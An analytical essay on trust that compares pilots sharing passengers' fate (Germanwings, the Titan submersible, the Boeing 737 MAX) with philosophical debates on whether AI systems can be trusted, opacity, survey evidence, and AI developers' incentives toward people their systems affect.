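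The experts the BEA consulted thought that routine in-depth psychological testing of every pilot would be neither productive nor cost-effective. The BEA instead recommended closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, support groups run by other pilots, and measures to reduce the financial harm of losing a licence. Pilots would then have less to lose by being honest about their mental health. An EASA task force did favour a psychological evaluation of all airline pilots before they enter service, though the co-pilot might well have passed one when he was healthy.

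### The Titan submersible

Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, wanted to live, and he often piloted the company's submersible, the *Titan*, which took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. In 2018 David Lochridge, an employee, sent the company's directors a report on the *Titan*'s safety problems. "I have no desire to die," Rush told him at a meeting the next day, according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*. Rush added that diving in the *Titan* was among the safest things he would ever do, and Lochridge lost his job immediately afterwards. In June 2023 the hull imploded during a dive, killing Rush and the four people with him.

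The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) blamed OceanGate's poor design and testing, among other failures. No authority had certified or inspected the *Titan*. Its hull was made of carbon fibre glued to titanium, and OceanGate had never worked out how many dives the hull could survive. In 2019 an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking during a test dive in an earlier hull and warned Rush that the hull might fail catastrophically. OceanGate later found a large crack in that hull and replaced it. During the 2022 season, sensors on the new hull recorded signs of serious structural damage, but the company did not act on them.

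A pilot can weigh only the risk he believes he is taking. Suppose the true chance of disaster on a dive is 1 in 100, but he thinks it is 1 in a million. If he values his life at $10 million, he will put his expected loss at $10, when it is really $100,000. He will then dive for a gain of $50, sincerely believing it is worth the risk. His presence on board is evidence that he is confident, but passengers also need to know whether he is right. The Coast Guard concluded that Rush's portrayal of the *Titan* as indestructible gave passengers and regulators a false sense of safety, and his willingness to dive in it must have strengthened that impression.

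A well-informed person's refusal to get in would have been better evidence. According to ABC News' *Were warning signs ignored?*, the company's lead engineer, Tony Nissen, testified that he had declined to pilot the *Titan* several years before the accident, telling Rush, "I'm not getting in it." But Nissen also said he had tried to hide his clashes with Rush from others in the company, so passengers had little chance of hearing about his refusal.

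### Food tasters and remote pilots

The journalist Philip Ross argued in IEEE Spectrum's *When Will We Have Unmanned Commercial Airliners?* that shared fate isn't necessary for trust either. He pointed out that restaurants don't employ food tasters to reassure their customers, and defence lawyers who lose a case don't go to jail with their clients. In his view, professionals usually need only demonstrate competence, and autopilots that can land a fighter jet on an aircraft carrier have demonstrated a good deal of it.

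Ross is right that people often trust without shared fate, as patients do. But diners rely on more than the chef's competence. Health inspectors visit his kitchen, and he could lose his business if he poisoned anyone. Kings employed food tasters because they feared malice, and a skilled cook can be malicious. The examples show that other motives can replace shared fate, but they don't show that competence makes motives unimportant.

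Demonstrating competence is also harder for an airliner than for a restaurant. If pilotless planes had a fatal accident once in every 5.6 million flights, the current average, their chance of completing *n* flights without one would be about *e*^(−*n* / 5.6 million), which falls to 5% at about 16.8 million flights. Airlines would therefore need roughly 17 million flights without a fatal accident to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that pilotless planes were no more dangerous than today's. That is over 40% of the flights IATA counted worldwide in 2025. Ross expected pilotless aircraft to start with jobs such as inspecting pipelines and carrying freight, which would build up a record without risking passengers, but a small drone's record over empty country is limited evidence about an airliner's safety at a busy airport.

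Remotely piloted aircraft give some idea of how pilots behave when they don't share the aircraft's fate. Joslin, in *Remote pilots and ‘shared fates’*, quotes transcripts from accidents involving American military drones, in which the operators sound oddly detached. One says, "I think it just fell out of the sky." Joslin, who teaches aeronautics, says that remote pilots have performed unnecessarily risky manoeuvres, and that they fly less aggressively when their control station imitates the aircraft's motion. He suggests giving them a "virtual shared fate" through vibration, engine noise and the smell of smoke.

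These drones carried no passengers, so their operators may have been careless with equipment rather than with lives. An operator in a moving chair knows he is in no danger, so if the motion makes him more careful, the calculation about the value of his life cannot explain why. The motion may give him a better sense of what the aircraft is doing, or it may remind him of what is at stake. A company could reproduce either benefit on the ground, but the operator would still lack a pilot's reason to refuse a dangerous order from his employer, because his own life would not be at risk.

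### The system behind the pilot

Pilots risk their own lives along with their passengers', and they have to prove repeatedly that they are fit to fly. In the nine months before the Germanwings crash, the captain had renewed his qualification to fly the Airbus A320 and passed a medical examination, a proficiency check (which tests how pilots handle emergencies) and a "line check" (in which an examiner observes a pilot on ordinary flights). British doctors go through revalidation far less often.

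Regulators certify the aircraft as well as the people who fly it. American and European rules require a manufacturer to show that any failure that would destroy an airliner is extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Because tests cannot last that long, the manufacturer has to combine the failure rates of individual parts and show that backups would take over. The result depends on the manufacturer's assumptions about how parts fail and how pilots react.

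When a plane does crash, investigators such as the BEA try to find out why, and leave questions of blame to the courts. Confidential reporting lets the industry learn from mistakes that have not yet killed anyone. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report such errors to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly.

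Pilots share their passengers' fate, but accident figures show that other factors also affect safety. IATA counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight of them were fatal and killed 394 people on board. From 2021 to 2025, African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights, while those in North Asia had 0.18. Shared fate cannot explain this difference of about fifty-fold, because pilots in both regions share their passengers' fate. It also cannot explain why fatal accidents have become rarer, from one in 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 to one in 5.6 million more recently, because pilots were on board in both periods.

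Training, maintenance, airports and oversight are more likely explanations. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, credits the industry's safety record to similar factors, including certification and air traffic control. In 2025, airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. IATA has an interest in promoting its own audit, and careful airlines may be more likely to volunteer for it, so the audit probably accounts for only part of the difference.

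Accident investigation is less reliable than its reputation. IATA found that governments completed only 63% of the reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their international obligations, and only 19% in Africa. But regions that complete more reports are not always safer. The former Soviet republics, for example, completed the most, at 81%, yet had a higher accident rate than North Asia, which completed 67%. A good report prevents accidents only if airlines and regulators act on it, and they can also act on reports from other regions.

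Few passengers know any of this. Most board calmly because planes hardly ever crash. That record is good evidence because an airline cannot hide a crash, whereas an unnecessary operation can go unnoticed forever. A passenger can infer from it that the whole system works, even if she couldn't name its parts, but she learns almost nothing about her particular pilot. This fits security expert Bruce Schneier's remark that people trust the airline more than the pilot. Sharing the pilot's fate probably adds most to her confidence in situations that no inspector could foresee, when he has to improvise and she wants him to try as hard as she would.

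### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of a new Boeing airliner killed 346 people. The pilots had valid licences, faced the same risk as their passengers, and fought to save their planes, but the danger came from software designed by people who did not share that risk.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward on the wings, which tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without the pilots doing anything. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the wings met the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly during a normal climb.

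Boeing did not tell airline pilots that MCAS existed. The company wanted to sell the MAX as a plane that experienced 737 pilots could fly without costly simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. By then Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but the FAA officials who decided on training did not know this.

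The FAA had also delegated much of the certification to Boeing. American law allows a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on the regulator's behalf, partly because they know the aircraft best. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing by November 2016. Boeing paid the employees who represented the FAA. House committee investigators later found that 39% of the employees who answered a 2016 internal survey had perceived undue pressure.

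Boeing also relied on pilots in its safety analysis, assuming that a crew would recognise an MCAS malfunction and respond within about four seconds. The House investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, soon after it left Jakarta. The crew pulled the nose up more than 20 times before the plane dived into the sea, killing 189 people. The evening before, another crew had survived the same fault on the same plane by switching off the motor that MCAS used. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them, but they did not know what had caused the problem.

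Boeing then told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots how to switch off the motor. The FAA estimated in an internal analysis that, without a correction, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The pilots switched off the motor, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not move the controls by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

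Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. The FAA allowed it to return in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors and limited how often it could act. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Prosecutors charged only one employee, and a jury acquitted him.

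Shared fate helps only if the person who shares it also has the knowledge and control to avoid the danger. The MAX's pilots had every reason to avoid a crash, but they had to find out about MCAS from its effects, while the knowledge they needed was with Boeing's designers. Those designers are the closest parallel in aviation to AI developers, who also write software that other people depend on and are usually somewhere else when it fails, though a large enough disaster might reach them too. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's staff also shows how an outside check can lose its independence when only the manufacturer fully understands the product.

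In some ways the MAX was an easier case than AI. MCAS followed simple rules, and investigators could reconstruct almost everything it did from the flight recorders. Regulators also had the power to ground every MAX in the world. Even with these advantages, they did not ground the planes until days after the second crash.

### Would passengers fly without a pilot?

Most people say they would rather have a pilot on board. In a survey of 8,000 air passengers by the investment bank UBS, 54% said they would refuse to board a remotely controlled plane (Fortune, 2017). *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you* (Ambrosi, 2024) cites a survey in which nearly 80% of American adults said remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe. Another survey found that 76% of respondents worldwide would be uncomfortable on a plane without a pilot.

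The Air Line Pilots Association, whose president is Ambrosi, commissioned the American survey, and the worldwide one came from the International Transport Workers' Federation. Both organisations represent people who could lose their jobs to automation. UBS advises investors and estimated that pilotless technology could double airlines' profits, yet its survey also found a majority against. The surveys asked different questions, so their percentages are hard to compare.

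These answers may be less firm than they look. IEEE Spectrum describes an informal experiment by Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When she asked her students whether they would fly from Boston to Los Angeles in a pilotless plane, two or three raised their hands. When she offered an imaginary $50 fare, more than half did. A show of hands among engineering students is weak evidence about the general public, and UBS found that cheaper tickets would not persuade its respondents.

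People may also be judging automation they have already flown with. Just after the second MAX crash, Undark (2019) pointed out that the public may not know how much of flying is automated. In *From Fear to Trust*, Wynns and Amir asked people online to imagine landing at night in fog, when an automatic landing has clear safety advantages. In two experiments with 2,431 participants in total, those who read that the autopilot was in use felt less safe. Anxiety, education and experience of flying did not change the effect. The researchers name no funder.

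In a further experiment with 1,208 people, participants felt safer when they read that the pilot and the autopilot worked as a team. The researchers attribute this to participants imagining the pilot as actively involved rather than passively watching. Such a description may reassure passengers, but it does not make the crew more alert, and the fear of an inattentive pilot has some basis. In 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 failed over the Atlantic, and the co-pilot held the nose up until the plane stalled. According to IEEE Spectrum, automation had taken over so many routine tasks that the pilots had lost some of their skill at flying by hand.

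### One pilot instead of two

Manufacturers are currently more interested in removing one pilot than both. EASA has studied their proposal to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. In 2022 the agency said that solo flying could start in 2027 (Fortune, 2022). In January 2025 it put off its decision until 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

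A study EASA completed in May 2025 found that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot fly while the other rests was as safe as having two at the controls. A lone pilot might fall ill or doze off, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. The second pilot might be too groggy just after waking to help in an emergency. Both pilots would still be on board and share the passengers' fate, so EASA was in effect judging that their wish to survive could not replace a second alert person.

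The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, took a stronger position at the 2025 assembly of the United Nations' aviation agency. It argued that automation cannot replace a missing pilot without compromising safety, and doubted that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. Its members' jobs and the manufacturers' sales both depend on the answer. EASA, which neither sells planes nor represents pilots, left open the possibility that better cockpits might change its conclusion. In 2026, airlines still fly passengers with at least two pilots.

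## Whether an AI system itself can be trusted

If airlines removed both pilots, a passenger would have nobody in the cockpit to trust. She could rely on the autopilot to land the plane, as passengers already do on some foggy nights. But if it flew into a hill, it is hard to say whether the autopilot could have betrayed her, or only its designers and the airline. The argument about AI developers assumes that only people can betray trust, and it would need revising if an AI system could be trusted as people are, not just relied on.

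In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which applied the word "trustworthy" to the technology as well as to the people and organisations around it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

### Why a machine may only be reliable

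Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, accepts that an AI system can be competent and that people can have confidence in it and be vulnerable to it. But he thinks trust also involves the possibility of betrayal and an expectation that the trustee will act out of goodwill or a sense of commitment. A programmer can make a machine imitate concern, but nothing that happens to the user matters to the machine. Some theories leave out motives and treat trust as a prediction of what the trustee will do. An AI system can meet their conditions, but Ryan thinks these theories describe reliance rather than trust.

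Ryan discusses an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a humanlike robot at the wheel. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, but the robot won't drive through a red light. Tavani would feel let down, but he admits it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him, since its software didn't allow it to run the light. The example is less decisive than it seems, because a human chauffeur who stopped at the light might not have betrayed anyone either. But Tavani could plead with a chauffeur, and would rightly resent one who refused out of spite.

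Ryan also worries that calling machines trustworthy will help companies escape responsibility. Some writers argue that when a system learns, nobody controls it enough to be fairly blamed for what it does. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision.

Pepijn Al's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* starts with the purpose of trust. When we trust a friend with a secret, we show him that we are counting on him, and a trustworthy friend takes this as an extra reason to keep it. But a driver's trust doesn't make a car less likely to break down, and YouTube's algorithm doesn't give better recommendations to people who trust it. Blaming an AI system is equally pointless, since scolding Google Maps for a wrong turn won't improve its next route, though complaining to Google might.

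This argument has an advantage over Ryan's because it depends less on what goes on inside the trustee. One can find out whether trusting something changes how it behaves. Pepijn Al thinks people can trust dogs, which respond to trust, and hospitals, whose staff can respond to it. Recommendation systems are a slightly harder case because they do react to their users. Someone who lets YouTube play whatever comes next supplies data that may change her later recommendations. But the system would react the same way if she had fallen asleep, so it is not responding to her trust.

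Both philosophers conclude that people should direct their trust and blame at the developers and users of AI systems. This is sensible advice about blame, but it doesn't rule out trusting a machine as well. A dog's owner may have to pay for its bites even if people can trust the dog. A court could likewise hold a developer liable whatever people called its product.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

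A climber who is satisfied with her rope stops thinking about it. Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that she then trusts the rope rather than merely relying on it. Trust in this sense means relying on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. She can still question the rope after a bad fall, but she is generally disposed not to.

Nguyen describes a walker who trusts firm ground and thinks about other things as she crosses it. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, she tests each step and does not trust the ground even when she puts her weight on it. She is merely disappointed if it gives way there, but she is shocked if apparently solid ground collapses, and Nguyen thinks it natural for her to speak of betrayal. People use this kind of trust to make outside things part of their own thinking and acting. Someone who follows her online calendar without question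 uses it much as she uses her memory, and she can feel betrayed by either. Nguyen does not claim that the calendar deserves moral criticism, or that this is the only form of trust.

Nguyen rejects the objection that the climber really trusts the manufacturer rather than the rope. With an old rope, the manufacturer's intentions hardly matter, because the climber needs to know what this particular rope has been through. The objection also can't explain trust in the ground, which nobody manufactured.

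Nguyen's account describes well how people use a navigation app on a familiar phone, but it applies the word "trust" very broadly. Kant's neighbours may well have trusted his daily walk in this sense, and the woman who missed her train probably trusted her alarm clock. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, raise a similar doubt about a theory by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, on which a doctor begins to trust a medical system when she stops checking its performance, and ask why reliance should become trust at that point, since people often rely on things without monitoring them.

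People do take the unquestioning attitude, whatever we call it, but taking it toward something does not mean they have good reason to rely on it. The attitude is also riskier toward an AI system than toward a rope. A rope wears out, but its maker seldom gains anything by weakening it after the sale. A company can change a search engine overnight to favour its advertisers, and users who have stopped questioning the results are the least likely to notice.

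### What "trustworthy AI" could mean

Suppose an AI system accurately predicts which job applicants will stay longest, partly by rejecting young women who might take maternity leave. It is reliable, but few people would call it trustworthy. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) want to keep the term for distinctions like this. They accept that current systems have no motives or goodwill, but they treat trust in AI as distinct from trust between people, though the two share a common core. They use "trustworthy AI" to capture the values involved in how people design and use a system.

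Durán and Pozzi give the harsher example of a neural network that classifies people as criminals from photographs of their faces. Even if the network were accurate, a judge who sent someone to prison because of the shape of his nose would violate his rights. It makes sense to call such a system untrustworthy, but people chose to build and use it. Someone wronged by its use would have reason to resent those people, and could cite the system's behavior as evidence against them.

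Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, argue that AI systems have obligations of their own, and define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. An AI system ought to work in a certain way because it has a function, just as a heart ought to pump blood. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that, in their account, a function can come from the designer's intentions or from a history of successful performance. The obligations apply only in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs has not failed to meet them.

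Kelp and Simion also doubt that it is absurd to say that a machine can betray someone. They borrow Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His co-workers may predict that he will bring them, but they have no right to the sandwiches and cannot feel betrayed if he stops. If betrayal depends on such a right, then a driver whose satnav sends her into a river has a better claim to feel betrayed than the co-workers do, because the satnav ought to have worked.

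Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup object that YouTube's recommendation system might keep people watching, which is its function, by promoting conspiracy theories, and would then seem perfectly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which is not part of its function.

The answer is consistent, but a viewer would learn very little from hearing that such a system is trustworthy. Designers largely decide what a system is for, and they may not have built it to benefit the people it affects. A bank's lending system may be designed to avoid bad debts. The bank can rely on it for that, but an applicant who wants fair treatment has to ask what the bank was trying to achieve.

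Kelp and Simion also give a practical reason for wanting a theory on which trust in AI systems can be rational. These systems are much better than doctors at diagnosing some cancers, and patients who do not trust them may refuse to rely on them. But evidence that a system finds more tumours could persuade a patient to rely on it, whether or not she believed it had obligations.

Durán and Pozzi describe a compromise proposed by Philip Nickel, who connects trust between people with obligation. In his view, a doctor trusts an AI system when she gives it some of her discretion and expects it to work as it should, but its designers and developers are obliged to make it work. Durán and Pozzi object that this seems to amount to trusting the designers. Other writers accept that conclusion, including *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, which treats trust in AI as a metaphor for trust in the people who design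 or use it.

If developers cannot foresee everything a system will do, trusting them is not enough to establish that the system can be trusted. A developer may be honest and still release a system with a dangerous fault, or be cynical and release one that works perfectly. Users therefore need evidence about the version of the system they are using, as well as about the people who can change it.

### Agents that plan and explain themselves

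Ryan wrote about narrow AI, which performs limited tasks, and set aside general AI as speculative. In 2026, AI agents plan long tasks, discuss their choices and follow values their developers have written down. An agent that books a holiday may choose the flights and decide when to consult its user. Unlike a rope, it has the kind of discretion that Baier thought made trust both useful and dangerous.

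Pepijn Al's test also gives a less clear result for these agents. If a user tells an agent she is counting on it to get her to a funeral on time, it may allow more time between connecting flights. Her words are part of its input, so expressing trust can change what it does. A friend would respond to the same words, but he would also risk the friendship if he let her down. An agent may have nothing comparable to lose, and may not even keep a record of the conversation.

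Some philosophers thought machines had enough agency for trust even before there were AI agents that could plan. Durán and Pozzi describe an argument by Georg Starke and colleagues about the Berlin key, which a resident can take out of the lock only by locking the door. Because the key helps make people lock up, Starke and colleagues count it as an agent in a minimal sense. A sense of agency that includes keys is too weak to show much about trust. An AI agent that can plan is a better candidate for trust, but it still has no savings or professional licence that a court could take away.

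Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* points out that people trust each other without understanding each other's neurons, because they can justify themselves, respond to criticism and behave consistently. It suggests that opacity might be a less severe problem if AI systems did something similar. Consistency is useful evidence of trustworthiness, especially over many different tasks. A system's explanation is weaker evidence, because it is another output of the same system and may not describe what produced the decision. People also invent reasons after the fact, but their colleagues often remember what they said before and can hold them to it.

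An AI agent's written values resemble commitments, and Hawley thinks people can trust someone to keep a commitment whatever their motive. But the developer wrote these values and can rewrite them in the next version without telling the user, so the commitment seems to be mainly the developer's. If a holiday-booking agent promises impartial advice and an update then makes it favour its developer's hotels, the user has a complaint against the developer.

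In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Arianna Manzini and colleagues argue that users place trust in both an assistant and its developer, and that whether this trust is justified depends on competence and alignment. Alignment here means how well the interests and values of the assistant, the developer and the user fit together. The holiday agent could book every room flawlessly and still fail on alignment. Manzini and colleagues would look for evidence in the assistant's design, the developer's practices and oversight by third parties.

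Today's agents therefore make it more reasonable to ask whether the system itself is trustworthy, though the same question about its developer remains. Whether an agent could care about its user is unsettled. If one could, a premise of Ryan's argument would be false, but the user would still need evidence that this particular agent cared. Kind words would not be enough, because a system trained on human writing can produce them whether or not it cares.

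### The broker and the black box

A client who is strongly committed to fighting climate change gives her savings to a broker. The broker knows this, but earns her a good return by investing in coal and oil. von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, thinks the client could justifiably feel betrayed, although the broker was competent and stole nothing. He uses the case to argue that opacity prevents people from judging AI systems trustworthy:

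1. To judge someone trustworthy, one needs good reason to believe that he is competent and will act on one's behalf.
2. Acting on someone's behalf includes respecting her values, so it matters how and why he does the task.
3. One therefore needs some insight into how and why he does it.
4. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, does not offer this insight.
5. So people cannot judge such a system trustworthy, even if they know it is reliable.

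He illustrates the problem with Deep Patient, a network that researchers trained on 12 years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted illnesses such as diabetes and schizophrenia better than simpler algorithms did. But the researchers did not know how it reached its predictions, so they could not tell patients which factors put them at risk.

The broker example supports a weaker conclusion than von Eschenbach draws from it. The client can discover the betrayal from a list of her investments, without understanding the broker's mind. She could also forbid investments in coal and oil in writing and check the list every year. Checking what an AI system does can sometimes reveal problems in the same way. American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether offenders will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what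 defendants went on to do, and found that the program was much more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high-risk than white ones.

However, a program's results are not enough to judge it by. Later researchers questioned ProPublica's conclusion about racial bias, and von Eschenbach notes that a lack of transparency hid other serious concerns about the program. A defendant who wants to appeal against his score also needs to know what it was based on, because he cannot learn from the average error rate for people like him whether the program used a mistaken entry in his record.

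Von Eschenbach wants the kind of reasons a good doctor gives, which show a patient without years of medical study that a particular decision was competent and took the patient's interests into account. He does not demand an account of every connection in the network. He grants that human thinking is a black box too, and says that a brain scan would not help us decide whether to trust someone.

### Reliability without transparency

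Researchers have built tools to provide such reasons. Durán and Pozzi describe one that measures how strongly each piece of information influenced a result. In their example, a system classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains. The tool attributed this mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his ethnicity or country of origin. That would reassure someone who suspected racial discrimination, if she believed the tool.

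Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, see no good reason to automatically believe a tool that explains an AI system. The tool is also an algorithm, and it may ignore important variables or produce misleading groupings. A second tool could explain the first, but then someone would have to vouch for the second. Durán and Pozzi add that a bank could end up with a tool whose reports happen to suit the bank.

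The two papers therefore rely on evidence from outside the system. This includes open argument among experts, as well as the tests and track record that could justify a doctor in using opaque AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI system from the company BenevolentAI identified an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment. Experts could debate the drug's risks without examining the system's inner workings. Scientists outside the team using the system warned that baricitinib might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team agreed to be cautious about giving it to them.

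Durán and Pozzi acknowledge that a system can be reliable overall and still fail disastrously in a rare case. A high average can also hide frequent failures within a smaller group. Suppose a diagnostic system is right for 95% of all patients, and for 98% of a group that makes up nine-tenths of them. It is then right for only 68% of the rest, because 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. A patient in the smaller group who knew only the overall figure would be far too confident in her diagnosis.

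Durán and Jongsma say that a system's reliability can justify believing its result but cannot by itself justify acting on it. For example, a system may correctly predict that a treatment would prolong a patient's life, but the patient may still prefer to go home.

How much opacity matters seems to depend on whether anyone can check the system's answers. Koskinen argues that scientists can rely on AI but not trust it, because it cannot take responsibility, and that opacity makes their reliance blind. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers a counterexample in AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists can compare its predictions with shapes determined in the laboratory. A lender has no such test for the applicants it rejects, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid the loan. A mistaken refusal can therefore go unnoticed however long the system is in use.

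Other philosophers reply that if opacity disqualifies AI from being trusted, it also disqualifies people. Thomas Mitchell (2025) argues that opacity should not entirely prevent us from trusting AI, but leaves other objections open. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) observes that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense, and sometimes to themselves. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, notes that even science done entirely by humans risks error, because it generalises from limited evidence.

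People often trust minds they cannot see into, because they have other grounds for trust. A passenger cannot read her pilot's thoughts, but she knows that he almost certainly wants to live. A patient who cannot follow her doctor's reasoning still knows something about human motives and about what the doctor could lose. This knowledge makes it less important to see how the pilot or doctor thinks. People have fewer such grounds for trusting an AI system, so they need more evidence from tests or explanations. Opacity is a serious obstacle to trust mainly when that evidence is missing too.

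### What people say and what they do

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of these, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out that trust in this survey varied with the system's purpose. People were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than generative AI or AI in human resources.

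Stated trust also varies between countries. A review of over 500 studies, which Everett and colleagues discuss, put average trust at about 47 out of 100 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia. Some of this difference may come from who took part or from how people in different cultures answer questionnaires.

A person can rationally use something she does not trust. By Coleman's rule, how sure she needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose an office worker saves ten minutes if an AI system drafts an email well, and wastes five if she has to throw the draft away. She should use it if the chance of a good draft is above one-third. If she asked it for the dose of a dangerous medicine, and judged the possible harm to be a hundred times as large as the gain, she would need to be more than 99% sure of the answer. She might therefore use AI every day for emails and truthfully say in a survey that she does not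 trust it.

People may also use systems they don't trust because an employer requires it or because a company has replaced its telephone staff with a chatbot. Like Baier's shoppers, they rely without trusting. A programmer may use AI heavily because she can test the code it writes, so she does not need to trust it.

However, some heavy users do seem to have stopped questioning AI output. In the Melbourne survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. Everett and colleagues also describe a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but changed their judgements by similar amounts in response to both. People can therefore be less cautious about AI than they say they are. Studies disagree about whether making a system easier to interpret increases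 people's trust in it.

Experimenters have tried to measure trust in machines more directly by putting a machine in the second player's position in a trust game. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer did this in *Trust in humans and robots* (2020), using robots that copied choices people had made in that position. Participants invested similar amounts in humans and robots, but their social emotions afterwards differed. If fear of betrayal strongly discouraged people from trusting humans, they would probably have invested more in the robots.

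In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues reported nine experiments with several economic games. Participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but they exploited the AI more. So they felt little obligation to return the cooperation they expected from a machine.

These games may not measure the same thing with a machine as with a person. Everett and colleagues note that AI systems are unlikely to value money as humans do. A person who returns money gives up something he could have enjoyed, so returning it is evidence that he is trustworthy. A machine may give up nothing by returning it, so the first player learns about its programming but not about how it would behave if tempted.

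The games and the figures on use both leave out people who never chose to deal with the system. If a bank processes every loan application with AI, the figures count the bank as a user but don't record the views of its thousands of applicants, who would not consider themselves users.

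## Whose interests AI developers serve

People who depend on AI systems have different relationships with the companies that build them, and the same person could have good reason to trust a developer in one role but not in others. A bank that buys software to score loan applicants is a paying customer. It can test the software on its own past loans, negotiate a contract and switch to a competitor. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a rash pays nothing, and the developer makes money from her only if she later subscribes or if advertisers pay to reach her. She can stop using it, but she has little bargaining power and often can't tell whether the answer was any good. The loan applicant didn't choose the system and isn't the developer's customer, so the developer loses no business from her if the system treats her badly.

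### The bank is the client

Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on a loan when the borrower repays it and loses $5,000 when the borrower does not. By Coleman's rule, the bank should lend if the chance of repayment is above five in six, or about 83%. A woman who recently moved to the country has a 95% chance of repaying. But the software has data on few borrowers like her and estimates her chance at 80%, so the bank turns her down.

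The mistake also costs the bank money, because the loan would have earned it $700 on average, so its interests partly match hers. But suppose the bank turns away 100 such people a year, and the developer would charge $200,000 a year to correct their scores. The bank would gain only $70,000 a year from the correction, so it declines. If each applicant would have gained $3,000 from a loan, the correction would be worth $370,000 a year to the bank and the applicants together. But the applicants aren't involved in the sale, and probably don't know that the error exists.

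Greater accuracy would not always help applicants. The bank might ask for a second program that predicts which applicants have no other offer, so that it can charge them more. The more accurate the developer made this program, the more those applicants would pay.

The developer wants the bank to renew its contract, so it has a reason to take the bank's interests seriously. The bank has some reason to look after applicants, since it hopes to keep them as customers. But the developer has a commercial reason to care about the applicants only as far as the bank asks and pays for it. A doctor hired by an insurance company to examine a man claiming for a back injury is in a similar position. She reports to the insurer and does not treat him. But she has at least met him, and she could lose her licence for falsifying her report.

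In *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, Stamboliev (2026) uses Hardin's account to set a stricter standard that starts from citizens rather than users. An AI system should count as trustworthy only if it demonstrably encapsulates the interests of the people it affects. Stamboliev is especially concerned with vulnerable groups because research shows that algorithmic discrimination falls disproportionately on women, people of colour and non-binary people.

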